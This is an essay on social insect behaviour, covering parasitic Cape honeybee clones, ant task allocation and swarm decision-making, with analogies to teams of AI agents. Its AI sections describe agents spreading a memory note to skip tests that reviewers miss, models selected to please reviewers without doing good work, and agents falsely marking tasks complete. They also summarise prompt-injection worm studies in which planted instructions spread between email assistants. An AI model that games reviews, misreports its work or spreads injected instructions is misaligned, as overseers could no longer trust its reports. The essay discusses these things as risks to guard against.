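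Easy transport to new hosts also favours strains that exploit a host quickly. When two parasitic strains share a hive, the one that lays faster leaves more workers, even if the colony dies sooner. The colony's early death does the strain little harm when new hosts are close by. Neumann and Hepburn suggest that such competition may explain why the clone is more destructive than other Cape workers.

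In *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, Neumann and Pirk (2019) found that host colonies rejected most parasitic workers and defended themselves more strongly the second time they were exposed. The clone nevertheless occupied about 275,000 square kilometres. A colony can reject nearly every intruder and still be lost, because one successful parasite can produce thousands more.

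### What geneticists found, and where they disagree

Researchers have looked for a gene that switches Cape workers to producing daughters without mating (thelytoky). *Sex and the single bee*, an article from the BEE lab at the University of Sydney, describes an experiment in which Yagound and colleagues (2020) crossed Cape queens with African males, then crossed the hybrid queens with Cape males. Half the workers in the next generation had two copies of the version of the gene linked to thelytoky, and half had one. The version is recessive, so only workers with two copies should produce daughters this way. All the daughters the researchers sequenced carried markers for the gene GB45239 on chromosome 11, and no other region showed the same link.

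Earlier work had proposed that thelytoky results from a change of one amino acid in the protein encoded by another gene, GB46427, in a different part of the genome. *Attack of the dark clones* (2021) could not test this because its data contained no variants in the gene's protein-coding region, but it reports that the gene's activity differs about 9- to 26-fold between Cape workers that produce daughters and African workers that produce sons. The crossing experiment is strong evidence for GB45239 because crossing separates the gene for thelytoky from many other differences between Cape and African bees.

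Neither gene alone would explain the parasitism. Ordinary Cape workers also produce daughters without mating, and no one has reported their colonies collapsing as infested African colonies do. The 2016 study links parasitism to several parts of the genome, which makes sense if parasitism also depends on scent, ovary development and egg survival. Thelytoky passes on a successful combination of these traits almost intact.

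### Anarchistic honeybees

Workers can evade policing without cloning themselves. In 1994 Benjamin Oldroyd and colleagues described an Australian colony of European honeybees in which workers produced many males even though a queen was present. Such workers are called "anarchistic". They make more of a queen-like compound in their head glands, and their eggs carry queen-like esters that probably help them escape policing. Oldroyd and Ratnieks reported in 2000 that other workers removed these eggs less often than normal worker-laid eggs.

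Anarchistic colonies are rare, probably in part because the trait harms them. Delaplane compares anarchistic workers to cancer cells because they stop working for the colony once they lay. Sexual reproduction also breaks up the combinations of genes that the trait seems to need. If evading policing required particular versions of four unlinked genes, and a worker had one copy of each, only one in 16 of her sons would inherit all four, while a clonal daughter would almost always inherit them all. A wild queen also mates with many males, so a gene carried by one of them reaches only some of her workers.

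Oldroyd's group overcame these obstacles by inseminating queens with semen from workers' sons for several generations. This concentrated the relevant genes, and the researchers could keep anarchistic colonies going even when those colonies were less productive. They selected for worker reproduction itself, whereas colonies in the wild are selected for how many queens and males they produce.

Milder evasion may be common. The Wire Science describes research by Madeleine Beekman, Oldroyd and colleagues suggesting workers may produce as many as 4–6% of males, compared with the usual estimate of about 0.1%. If so, policing is less complete than previously thought.

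### How policing by signal favours imitation

Honeybee workers that police eggs judge them by a cue, so a worker whose eggs carry a more queen-like cue leaves more offspring. Strict policing increases this advantage. If one worker-laid egg in a hundred normally survives, a more queen-like coating that saves ten more per hundred increases the number of survivors elevenfold. If fifty normally survive, saving ten more increases it by only a fifth. However, strict policing also deters workers from laying, so such a coating has fewer chances to appear.

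Imitation is harder when a false signal has other consequences. In the common wasp, one hormone appears to control both a worker's fertility and the queen-like signals on her eggs. The 2020 wasp study suggests that a worker whose eggs smelled more like a queen's might also smell fertile herself and so provoke attacks. Evolution could eventually separate the egg signal from the worker's own fertility signal, which would make cheating easier.

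Workers of the Cape clone lay eggs that closely imitate a queen's, and those eggs develop into nearly exact genetic copies of the workers that laid them. Anarchistic bees also lay eggs that imitate a queen's, but their eggs produce sons, which inherit only half their mother's genes. Most Cape workers can copy themselves, but their eggs are more likely to be removed than the clone's. The clone also needed susceptible colonies to spread, and beekeepers supplied them.

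### Copying and selection among AI agents

Developers copy AI models exactly, so a version that has learned to satisfy a reviewer without doing good work could run in thousands of places at once. They also reuse prompts that seem to work. Entries in a shared memory are the closest parallel to the clone, because agents can copy them without a developer's involvement. Suppose an agent writes a note telling others to skip a slow test because reviewers never notice. Agents that follow the note finish sooner, so if the memory system ranks notes by how many completed tasks used them, more agents will see this one. They may then repeat it in notes of their own, even if no agent intends to spread it.

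Harmful content can spread between agents. In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built test email assistants and wrote a message that made an assistant copy the message's instructions into its replies. Other assistants stored those replies and could pass the instructions on. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents talking in pairs, and an altered image spread from one agent's memory through the population. People designed the content to spread in both cases, so these studies are weaker evidence that a flaw could arise by accident and spread because it passes review.

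Unlike bees, developers can read prompts and memory entries, trace where an entry came from, retrain a model or restore an earlier version of the whole system. But restoring an old model does not remove notes that a newer one left in shared memory. After the 1977 outbreak, beekeepers destroyed African colonies when they found Cape bees in them, yet the problem persisted locally for another four years. Retraining against the same review can also improve the imitation.

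A check works better if it relies on something the imitator was not selected to copy. The clone's eggs pass as queen-laid, but Martin and colleagues could recognise its workers by their dark colour. They could confirm the identification by dissection, because Cape workers have about 19 egg-producing tubes in each ovary and African workers have about four. Developers can similarly keep some tests out of training and use them only to look for problems. If they repeatedly discard versions that fail those tests, they also begin to select for versions that pass despite having the problems.

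## Harvester ants and clonal raider ants: dividing work without a manager

A colony whose members all have the same interests still needs some workers to forage and others to nurse the larvae. No ant assigns these tasks, so biologists explain the division of labour by studying what each worker responds to. Much of the experimental evidence comes from harvester ants, which adjust how many workers look for seeds, and from clonal raider ants, whose workers specialise even though they are almost identical.

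### How a response threshold works

In the most common explanation, a task that needs doing produces a stimulus, such as the hunger signals of larvae. Each worker has a response threshold, the strength of stimulus at which she becomes likely to take up the task. *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* attributes the standard model to Eric Bonabeau, Guy Theraulaz and Jean-Louis Deneubourg. The probability that a worker takes up a task is:

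*P* = *s*ⁿ / (*s*ⁿ + *T*ⁿ)

Here *s* is the strength of the stimulus, *T* is the worker's threshold, and *n* sets how sharply the probability rises around the threshold. When *s* equals *T*, the probability is one half.

Suppose *n* is 2 and the stimulus is 10. A worker with a threshold of 5 takes up the task with a probability of 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, and a worker with a threshold of 20 does so with a probability of 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2. The first worker therefore does most of the work, although the second is able to do it. If the first worker dies, the task goes undone and the stimulus rises, say to 20. The second worker's probability then rises to 400/(400 + 400) = 0.5, without any change in her threshold or any need for her to know that her nestmate is gone.

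The stimulus falls again as ants do the work. At each step of the model, it grows by a fixed amount *δ* and shrinks by *α* times the share of workers on the task, where *α* is their efficiency. It stops changing when that share equals *δ*/*α*. With *δ* = 0.6 and *α* = 2, the share settles at about 30%, though no worker knows that figure.

Differences between workers make the response gradual. If all the ants had the same threshold and *n* were very large, no idle ant would respond until the stimulus reached that threshold, and then all of them would. With varied thresholds, a slightly stronger stimulus recruits a few more workers.

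*Ants in a Labyrinth* cites good evidence for response thresholds in ants, bumblebees, honeybees, wasps and termites, but notes a lack of direct evidence that colonies with widely varying thresholds reproduce more. It can also be hard to tell which threshold matters. *Reappraising Social Insect Behavior through Aversive Responsiveness and Learning* reports that honeybee guards responded only to the strongest electric shocks, though one would expect them to react to weaker threats than other bees do. Bees that respond only to very sweet solutions tend to collect nectar, while bees that also respond to weak ones tend to collect pollen. In these cases, the specialists may be the bees that are most selective about a stimulus.

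### How harvester ants decide when to forage

Red harvester ants live in the deserts of the American Southwest and eat seeds that wind and floods have scattered. One ant can carry a seed home, so foragers don't need a scent trail. They lose water in the heat, and the colony recovers it by metabolising the fat in the seeds. If the colony sends out many ants when seeds are scarce, it can lose more water than it gains.

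Returning foragers give the colony information about the food supply. A forager almost always searches until she finds a seed and then goes straight home, so ants return more often when food is plentiful. Just inside the nest, they touch antennae with ants waiting to leave. Frequent contact with ants carrying seeds makes the waiting ants more likely to go. According to *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions*, no ant assesses how much food is available overall.

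Deborah Gordon's group at Stanford University tested this at a site in New Mexico where researchers have followed the same population since 1985. *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* (Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon, 2012) reports 62 trials with 13 colonies. In each trial, the researchers filmed the foraging trail for 20 minutes and kept returning foragers out of the nest from the fourth to the seventh minute. Software counted the ants crossing a line in each direction. Fewer ants left the nest while the researchers held back the returning ones, and departures took some time to recover afterwards. *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity* extends the design to 94 trials with 17 colonies over three years.

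The supply of seeds had not changed during those minutes. The colonies cut back because fewer ants were returning, which normally means that food is hard to find.

Prabhakar and colleagues also built a model of how each returning ant affects departures. The model follows *α*, which here stands for the rate at which ants leave the nest:

new *α* = old *α* − *q* × (ants that left) + *c* × (ants that returned with food) − *d*

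Each departure lowers the rate by *q* because it leaves fewer ants waiting near the entrance, and each return raises it by *c*. The term *d* makes the effect of earlier returns fade, although the researchers set it to zero in their simulations. The rate never falls below a small minimum, because a few ants go out even when none come back.

With *q* at 0.05, the value in the paper, ten departures without a return lower the departure rate from 0.8 ants per second to 0.3. When ants start returning, the rate climbs by *c* for each one, so departures recover with a delay. If *c* is also 0.05, the colony settles at one departure for each return. If *c* is 0.06, six ants leave for every five that return, so the number outside grows.

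The model reproduced the main pattern in the field data, but Prabhakar and colleagues chose the best value of *c* separately for each trial, which makes a good fit easier. Departures also followed returns more closely in the simulations than in the real colonies. The ants probably respond to other things as well, or vary more than the model allows.

For *Interactions Increase Forager Availability and Activity in Harvester Ants* (2015), Pless, Queirolo and colleagues dug away the soil above the chamber behind the nest entrance, covered the chamber with glass and filmed the ants inside. Ants that left to forage averaged 1.47 contacts per second, compared with 0.83 for ants that went back down into the nest. Contacts were most concentrated near the nest entrance and the tunnels leading down, so the routes that departing ants take could explain part of this difference. The removal experiments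 are better evidence that returning ants cause others to leave.

Pless and colleagues found a second, slower adjustment. When more foragers return, more ants go down into the deeper nest, which brings more ants up into the chamber. Contacts therefore affect, within seconds, whether a waiting ant leaves and, over several minutes, how many ants are waiting.

The same rule can protect a colony from dangers that no ant inside has seen. *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* describes a "timeout", in which ants stop leaving the nest when none have returned for a long time. A predator on the trail could cause a timeout by keeping ants from returning.

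### Clonal raider ants specialise even when they are nearly identical

Workers' thresholds could differ because of their age, size or genes, so researchers wanted to know what happens when workers differ in none of these. Clonal raider ants are suitable for this because they have no queens, and all the workers lay eggs at the same time without mating, which produces batches of genetically near-identical ants of the same age. Such a colony comes close to the clonal groups for which Gardner and Grafen's analogy with a single agent holds completely, so any division of labour has little to do with conflicts of interest.

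Yuko Ulrich and colleagues formed colonies of 1 to 16 such ants for *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour* (2018). They painted each ant with coloured dots so that software could recognise it, and followed the colonies for 45 days, according to Rockefeller University's *Ant-y social*. In this research, division of labour means that workers differ from each other in what they do and that each worker is consistent over time. Both the differences and the consistency increased with group size, and the researchers could already detect division of labour in groups of six. Larger groups also kept colony conditions more stable and raised more offspring per ant.

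*The emergence of division of labor among clonal ants* reports that the ordinary threshold model, with small fixed differences between workers, reproduced the results. The researchers had expected to need social interactions to explain them.

Group size matters in the model because a lone ant has to do everything. If she is slow to respond to hungry larvae, their hunger increases until she does. In a larger group, an ant with a lower threshold will probably feed them first, so the stimulus seldom becomes strong enough to recruit the others. Larger groups are also steadier because each ant makes up less of the workforce. Losing one worker removes a quarter of the workforce in a colony of four, but only about 6% in a colony of 16. In the model, group size itself accounted for most of the extra stability, and division of labour for a smaller part.

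An ant may feed larvae often only because she spends more time near them. To account for this problem, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave every colony the same stimulus in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*. They presented a dead ant of another species in three trials an hour apart, and counted how often each worker met the intruder and how often she tried to sting it. In one trial, an ant met the intruder 14 times without stinging, while another tried to sting it in 13 of 18 encounters. In groups of eight, a worker's rank in one trial predicted her rank in the next, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.46. In groups of four, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.41, and only the second was statistically significant.

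Workers in groups of eight also varied more than one would expect from having more ants alone. Li and colleagues conclude that the workers probably have different thresholds for attack. All three trials took place within a few hours, which is too short a time to tell whether these differences last.

### Thresholds do not explain everything

The simple model that succeeded in 2018 failed a more demanding test. In *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) tracked 120 colonies of clonal raider ants. Some colonies contained one type of worker, while others were an equal mix of two types that differed in genotype, age or body form. The researchers measured how widely each ant moved around its dish to estimate how much it worked away from the nest.

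If two types of ant differ only in their average threshold, the model makes three predictions. Mixed colonies should have more division of labour than colonies of one type. The average ant should do the same amount of each task in every colony, because each colony has the same work to get done. And the two types should behave more differently when they live together, since the type with the lower threshold takes over the task. None of the predictions held throughout:

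| Difference between the two types | When they live apart | When they live together |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model's prediction | Same average behaviour | They become more different |
| Genotype | One type stays at the nest more | They become more alike |
| Age | Young ants stay at the nest more | The difference does not change detectably |
| Body form (regular workers and larger ants with more ovary tubes) | No significant difference | They become more different |

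Mixing genotypes is the hardest case for the simple model, which predicts the opposite of what happened. Ulrich and colleagues could reproduce the result by also letting the two types differ in efficiency. In one of their simulations, demand for each task grows by 0.6 per step, and the types have efficiencies of 2 and 4.5. When the types live apart, the *δ*/*α* rule means that the less efficient ants must spend 30% of their time on a task and the more efficient ants only 13%. When they live together and respond about equally, both spend around 18%. The efficient ants work more because their nestmates leave the larvae hungrier, and the inefficient ants work less, so the two types become more alike without imitating each other.

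The effect of mixing also depended on the larvae. With larvae of one genotype, mixing changed one type of worker more than the other. Ulrich and colleagues reproduced this by changing how much work the larvae demand. If demand grows by 1.3 per step for each of two tasks, the less efficient ants would have to spend 65% of their time on each, which is impossible. They already work as much as they can without the other type, so mainly the efficient ants change when the types mix.

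The expanded model fits all the patterns, but it has more adjustable parameters than the simple one. The researchers also did not directly measure the ants' efficiency or the larvae's demand, which they describe as candidate explanations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the simple model than for the expanded one.

### Workers that do little

Many ants in a colony are inactive at any given time. The threshold model may explain why. A worker with a high threshold would stay idle while others keep up with the work, and so serve as a reserve.

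In a 2017 study, Daniel Charbonneau, Takao Sasaki and Anna Dornhaus tested this idea in the ant *Temnothorax rugatulus*. They removed the most active fifth of the workers from some colonies and the least active fifth from others. After losing their most active workers, colonies returned to their earlier level of activity because inactive ants began to work. Colonies that lost their least active workers did not replace them with newly inactive ones.

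Both results fit the threshold model. Removing busy ants lets the stimulus rise until others respond, while removing idle ants does not change the stimulus. But the experiment does not show that natural selection favoured inactivity because it provides a reserve. Ants may also be inactive because they are young, or because the colony has more workers than it needs at that moment.

### Programs that choose their own roles

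Researchers applied these ideas to simple software agents long before language models. *Polyethism in a colony of artificial ants* (Marriott and Gershenson, 2011) simulated colonies in which each ant either searched for food alone or followed trails to food that others had found. Colonies of only solitary searchers starved when all the food was in one patch. Colonies of trail followers did worse than solitary searchers when the food was spread out. When the food alternated between the two arrangements, colonies that could adjust their mix of roles kept larger and steadier populations than either of the other types.

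Those colonies adjusted according to the total amount of food each type of forager had recently brought back. Real harvester ants have no such total and have to rely on the ants they happen to meet.

SwarmWorld (2026), by Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler, tests whether roles also appear among language-model agents. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), hundreds of initially identical agents share a simulated world, where they gather materials, build devices and write programs to control them. Each agent observes only its surroundings. The researchers then remove the agents and use a simulator to test whether the devices keep working under disturbances the agents had not encountered, so an agent cannot improve the result by describing its device well.

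The agents came to specialise in exploring, building, maintaining devices or connecting groups without being assigned these roles. They usually reused a device after coming across it in the world, and less often after learning of it through messages. This is stigmergy, with finished devices guiding other agents as scent trails guide ants.

To test whether sharing a world helped, Pal and colleagues compared the societies with the best results from many separate attempts by isolated agents. The societies produced a wider and more resilient range of devices, but the isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single best device. Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, quotes the paper's description of this result as "a bounded form of swarm advantage".

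That limit may depend on the problem. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) describes a search for materials-physics results in which connected agents outperformed isolated ones with the same instructions, tools and quota. The connected agents searched more widely, combined each other's findings and built on them. Adding agents raised the best score on one physical model from 7.06 with five agents to 10.76 with 48, but didn't help on another, where it was 16.29 with five and 16.05 with 48. Each agent in the groups of 48 made about a quarter as many evaluations as each agent in the groups of five.

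In SwarmWorld, as in clonal raider ants, nearly identical individuals end up doing different things, but the cause may be different. Two copies of a language model in different places receive different inputs, and an agent that has built a device has a reason to maintain it. The models have also learned from human writing what builders and explorers do. The agents may therefore specialise without having anything like fixed thresholds.

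A small amount of imposed structure seems to help agents choose roles. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) ran 25,000 tasks with groups of 4 to 256 language-model agents. The best arrangement fixed the order agents acted in but let them choose their own roles. It scored 14% higher than central coordination and 44% higher than full autonomy, though weaker models did better with a rigid structure. A fixed order may help because later agents can see what earlier ones have left undone, much as a worker ant responds to hunger her nestmates have not relieved.

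Eight agents in Dochkina's experiment invented 5,006 differently named roles, and some agents chose to sit out a task. Sitting out resembles an ant's inactivity, but a reserve has a different value to a developer than to a colony. A colony needs weeks to raise a new worker and has to feed it, whereas a developer can start another copy of a model when there is work for it.

### Following a cue and knowing the goal

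The main difference between division of labour in an ant colony and in a team of language-model agents is that the agents can be told what the whole group is for and can reason about which task would help most. An ant can feed a hungry larva without representing the colony's need for new workers, because natural selection has favoured thresholds and cues that usually lead to the right amount of feeding.

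Knowing the goal helps when the usual cue is misleading. Harvester ants stayed in the nest while researchers held back their nestmates, even though there were still seeds outside. An agent that knew the purpose of foraging and knew about the researchers could have gone out anyway. Agents can also take on tasks without being given a cue, while an ant cannot respond to a need that never produced a cue for her ancestors. For example, a coding agent told to make a product usable by blind people might check whether screen-reading software works with it, even if that task isn't on the team's list.

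The agent still needs information about the state of the group. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) tested models that could see and communicate only locally, and the models struggled to plan ahead and adapt their strategy. Those models are now well behind the best ones, but better reasoning does not by itself give an agent information about what is happening outside its view.

An agent that reasons about the goal can also make mistakes that an ant cannot. It may misunderstand the goal, or understand it but be wrong about what the group needs. For example, an agent told to make a program reliable could decide that a working component needs replacing and break it. Harvester ants can respond to a misleading cue, but they do not work out a new plan from it.

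Copies of one model can also make the same mistake together. If ten copies read the same task board, all ten may start the same urgent task, or each may leave it, expecting another to take it, which is especially dangerous if the task is a safety check. Ants avoid this because they differ and their responses are partly random. Even if ten ants all have the same threshold of 20, when the stimulus is 10, each responds with a probability of 0.2. On average two respond, and the chance that none does is about 11%. If none does and the stimulus doubles, the chance that all ten ignore it again is about 0.1%.

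Designers of agent teams can prevent duplicate work more simply by letting only one agent claim a task at a time. The ants' method is more useful for tasks that nobody claims. A task board could raise an unclaimed task's priority as it waits and, past a limit, offer it to agents at random. Each agent would then have a reason to take the task, even if it had first left it to others.

A task's priority should fall only when the work is done. A larva stays hungry until an ant feeds it, so the stimulus lasts as long as the need. On a task board, an agent can mark a task complete when it has only started the work or wrongly concluded that the work is finished. The priority then drops to zero and no other agent looks at the task again. A test that runs separately and returns the task to the board whenever it fails would work more like the larva's hunger, as long as the agents cannot change the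 test.

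## Honeybee swarms and ant trails: how colonies choose, and how they go wrong

A honeybee swarm has to settle on one nest, whereas ants can divide themselves between several tasks. After the old queen leaves the hive with several thousand workers, the swarm hangs from a branch for a few days while several hundred of its oldest bees look for a cavity. The size of the cavity they choose affects whether the colony survives. About 74% of colonies in 40-litre hives live through the winter, compared with 28% in 15-litre hives, which hold less honey.

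### Scouts inspect each site for themselves

A scout that finds a promising cavity flies back and performs a waggle dance, which indicates the site's direction and distance. Scouts that follow the dance go to the site, inspect it and decide for themselves whether to dance for it. The dance therefore influences which sites a scout visits, but not how she rates them.

Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, tested how well swarms choose nest sites on Appledore Island in Maine, where natural sites are scarce because there are almost no trees. They gave five swarms, one at a time, a choice between a 40-litre nest box and four 15-litre boxes. Earlier trials had shown that bees would accept the small boxes but preferred the large one. Four of the five swarms chose the large box, including one that had found a small box nearly four hours before it found the large one.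 If swarms chose at random, a result this good would happen less than 1% of the time.

Scouts dance more for better sites. In two swarms that Seeley and Buhrman filmed, dances for a large box averaged 37.5 and 34.8 waggle runs, compared with 14.2 and 13.3 for a small one. A good site therefore attracts new scouts faster and can overtake a mediocre site that scouts found earlier.

But a single bee's dance is an unreliable guide. Researchers later marked 78 scouts and found that those from a large box danced three times as many circuits on average as those from a small one, but some danced hundreds of circuits and others none. When one bee was drawn at random from each group, the large-box bee had danced more in 81% of comparisons. When the dances of six bees from each group were added together, the large box had the higher total in all 40 comparisons. This random grouping assumes that the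 bees' errors are independent, which is roughly true of scouts that inspect a site separately.

A swarm is most likely to miss a good site when only one or two bees know about it. The swarm that chose a small box did so because neither of the two scouts that discovered the large one danced for it. Such failures are probably uncommon, since 86% of the marked scouts that were first to find a box danced for it after their first visit, compared with 55% of those that came later.

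Scouts also lose interest in a site over time. Each time a bee returns to the swarm, she dances about 17 fewer circuits than before, and soon after she stops dancing she stops visiting the site. A scout that begins with 80 circuits would perform 80, 63, 46, 29 and 12, or 230 in total, while one that begins with 30 would perform 30 and 13, or 43. The decay turns a lead of less than three to one into one of more than five to one. It also lets support for a poor site disappear without any bee comparing it with a better one.

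### A quorum starts the move

About an hour before the swarm takes off, scouts begin piping, a sound that prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles. Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, investigated whether scouts start piping when all the dancers favour one site or when enough bees have gathered at one site.

The researchers filmed the dances of four swarms, recorded the piping and counted the scouts at two nest boxes. Piping started when at least 10 to 15 bees were at one of the boxes, even if the dancers still disagreed. In one swarm, nearly all the dances were for the same box throughout, but the piping started and stopped. It started three times, when about 20 or more bees were at the box, and stopped twice, when the number fell to about ten. Agreement among the dancers was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for piping to start.

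A later experiment gave stronger evidence that the number of bees at a site matters. Researchers offered each of four swarms either one nest box or five identical boxes close together. The five boxes spread the scouts out, so it took longer for enough of them to gather at any one box, and piping and takeoff began much later.

Deciding by quorum is faster than waiting for every dancer to agree, because a single scout cannot hold up the swarm. A quorum still requires several bees to have visited the site, so one bee's mistake is unlikely to determine the choice. But a swarm can take off while its scouts are divided. One of Seeley and Visscher's swarms did so, split in the air and settled again after moving about 40 metres. It succeeded an hour later, when most of the dancing was for one box. A swarm that the German biologist Martin Lindauer observed in the 1950s lost its queen when it split.

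### Stop signals and how they break a deadlock

Scouts can also discourage each other from dancing. A bee gives a stop signal by butting her head against a dancer and vibrating for a fraction of a second. One signal rarely ends a dance, but several make the dancer more likely to stop.

Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, gave two swarms a choice between two identical nest boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow, then recorded which bees sent stop signals to which dancers:

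| Stage | Signals from scouts of the other box | Signals from scouts of the dancer's own box |
|---|---|---|
| While the swarm was choosing | 213 | 24 |
| After it had chosen | 185 | 210 |

While the swarm was choosing, scouts mainly silenced dancers for the rival box. In this process, called cross-inhibition, supporters of one option suppress supporters of another. After the choice, scouts signalled about equally to dancers for both boxes, which probably helps bring them all back to the swarm before it leaves.

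The researchers also watched two swarms that had only one box to consider. Before these swarms chose, 26% of dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. It is not known how scouts recognise a dancer for a rival site. The paint was probably not the cue, because unmarked dancers in other swarms also received stop signals.

Cross-inhibition matters most when two sites are equally good. Without it, each site could keep about half the scouts and the swarm might never choose. In a model by Seeley and colleagues, this deadlock persisted if stop signals were rare or if scouts sent them to all dancers alike. When scouts sent enough signals to dancers for the rival site, a small chance lead grew until one site had most of the scouts. The researchers directly observed scouts aiming stop signals at rivals, but they did not remove the signals from a real swarm, so the evidence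 that the signals break deadlocks comes from the model.

### Cross-inhibition in robot swarms

Robots can follow the same rule, which makes it easier to test. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2026) compares cross-inhibition with direct switching, in which a robot adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Under cross-inhibition, a robot that receives a conflicting opinion first becomes uncommitted and can then adopt the next opinion it receives. Under both rules, robots spend longer advertising options they rate more highly.

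The researchers added influences that do not reflect the opinions of the rest of the swarm. Some robots might never change their opinion, an attacker might alter messages, or a robot might pick up an opinion directly from its surroundings. The equations can represent all three as a share *η* of opinion updates.

The equations show why the two rules behave differently. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of robots that favour each option and *u* the share that are uncommitted. If the options are equally good and the outside influences favour neither, the lead *a* − *b* changes at these rates:

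- Direct switching: −*η*(*a* − *b*)
- Cross-inhibition: [(1 − *η*)*u* − *η*/2](*a* − *b*)

Under direct switching, any outside influence shrinks the lead and returns the swarm to an even split. Under cross-inhibition, the larger group recruits more of the uncommitted robots, so its lead can grow. At an even split, a third of the robots are uncommitted, and substituting *u* = 1/3 shows that a lead grows as long as *η* is below 0.4. (This version assumes that outside influences also make a robot uncommitted before it changes sides. If they make it switch at once, the limit is about 0.17.)

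Zakir and colleagues checked their models with simulations and 24 runs of 50 small robots on a floor of red and blue tiles. When one option was only 8% worse than the other, direct switching produced a stable majority for the better option only if *η* was about 0.05 or less. Cross-inhibition gave faster decisions and larger majorities across a much wider range of *η*.

But the majority sometimes favoured the worse option. With no outside influence, direct switching was usually more accurate than cross-inhibition. Cross-inhibition made fewer such mistakes in larger swarms, where chance fluctuations matter less. Moderate outside influence could also help by dislodging a swarm from the worse option.

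A long deadlock can also be informative. Zakir and colleagues suggest direct switching for robots that report to a human operator, because a narrow or unstable majority is a sign that the choice is difficult. Cross-inhibition suits robots that have to act without help. The same applies to a team of AI agents whose principal could step in, since a rule that always produces a clear majority would hide how close the choice was.

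### The swarm as a single learner

The swarm gradually shifts towards the better sites without any scout having to compare them all. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a simplified model, this process is mathematically equivalent to one agent learning by trial and error.

In this model, each bee inspects her current site, advertises it in proportion to her estimate of its quality, then switches to the first site she sees advertised. The swarm corresponds to a single learner facing a "multi-armed bandit", a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. The share of bees at a site corresponds to the probability that the learner chooses that option, and each bee's inspection corresponds to one trial.

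Suppose there are *N* bees, a share *p* of them are at one site, and the average quality estimate across the swarm is *v*. If a bee at that site estimates its quality as *r*, her advertising raises the site's share by (1/*N*)(*r*/*v*)(1 − *p*), and every other site loses bees in proportion to its own share. Soma and colleagues call this rule Maynard-Cross Learning. Adding up the effects of all the bees gives a simple result, where *q* is the site's average quality estimate:

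new *p* = *p* × *q*/*v*

For example, suppose two sites with qualities of 0.8 and 0.4 each start with half the bees. The average quality is 0.6, so the better site's share rises to 0.5 × 0.8/0.6, or 67%. In the next two rounds it rises to 80% and then 89%. The ratio of bees at the better site to bees at the other doubles each round because the better site is twice as good. The same formula describes how the foraging gene spread in the earlier example of twenty colonies.

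The proof assumes an infinite swarm in which every bee is equally likely to meet any other. In simulations with ten sites, 500 scouts were enough to follow the rule closely and find the best site, while very small swarms often settled on a worse one. Real swarms have roughly 200 to 500 scouts. The model also leaves out stop signals, the quorum and scouts that discover sites on their own, so the result applies only to the part of nest choice that depends on recruitment by dancing.

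The single learner's reward is whatever determines how strongly the bees advertise a site. If scouts danced most for the nearest site, the same learning rule would lead the swarm to choose the nearest site. AI agents that copy each other's highly rated methods could similarly learn, as a group, to maximise the ratings.

Copying alone also cannot bring back an option that has lost all its supporters. This matters more for foraging than for choosing a nest if the best site stays the best for the few days a swarm needs to choose, because a good food source can run out and a better one can appear. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* models bees foraging at two feeders that change in quality, and reports that how the bees inhibit each other strongly affects how well the colony adapts.

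### Ant trails can hold a colony to poorer food

A honeybee has to keep dancing to keep recruiting, whereas an ant's scent trail, a form of stigmergy, goes on recruiting after the ant has left. The ants that follow the trail strengthen it. This positive feedback lets a colony concentrate on a good food source within minutes, but it can also prevent the colony from switching to a better one.

Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues described the choice with a formula in 1990, after watching Argentine ants at a fork between two branches. If *A* and *B* ants have already used the two branches, the probability that the next ant takes the first is:

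(*k* + *A*)ⁿ / [(*k* + *A*)ⁿ + (*k* + *B*)ⁿ]

Values of about 20 for *k* and 2 for *n* fitted the ants' behaviour. When neither branch has a trail, the next ant is equally likely to take either. If 100 ants have used the old branch and none has used the new one, the probability that the next ant takes the new branch is 20²/(20² + 120²), or less than 3%.

Suppose the new branch leads to richer food, and ants returning from it leave twice as much scent. Of the next 100 ants, about three take the new branch and add as much scent as six ordinary ants, while the other 97 strengthen the old trail, so the richer source falls further behind. If both sources had appeared at the same time, the ants would have divided evenly at first and the richer source would probably have won. Evaporation does not solve the problem as long as ants keep renewing the old trail.

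Experiments have found this effect in real colonies. In *Collective decision making through food recruitment* (1990), Ralph Beckers, Deneubourg and colleagues offered black garden ants a rich and a poor sugar solution. Colonies chose the rich solution when both were available from the start, but stayed with the poor one if they had established a trail to it before the rich one was added. In 1989, Simon Goss and colleagues gave Argentine ants a long route to food and added a shortcut half an hour later. Most of the ants kept using the long route.

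Ant colony optimization, the path-finding method based on these trails, has the same problem. Its programs counter this by making the simulated scent evaporate, and a version by Thomas Stützle and Holger Hoos also limits how strong or weak each trail can get, so that every route keeps some chance of being tried. AI agents that coordinate through a shared file could need a similar rule if they tend to repeat whichever method the file mentions most.

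### Army ants that circle until they die

An ant mill is a worse failure than a trail to poor food, because the ants follow a loop that leads to no food. Army ant workers are nearly blind and find their way mainly by scent and touch. If a group loses contact with the rest of the colony and its leading ants come across the group's own trail, they may follow it, forming a loop. Each ant then follows the ones ahead and adds scent for the ones behind.

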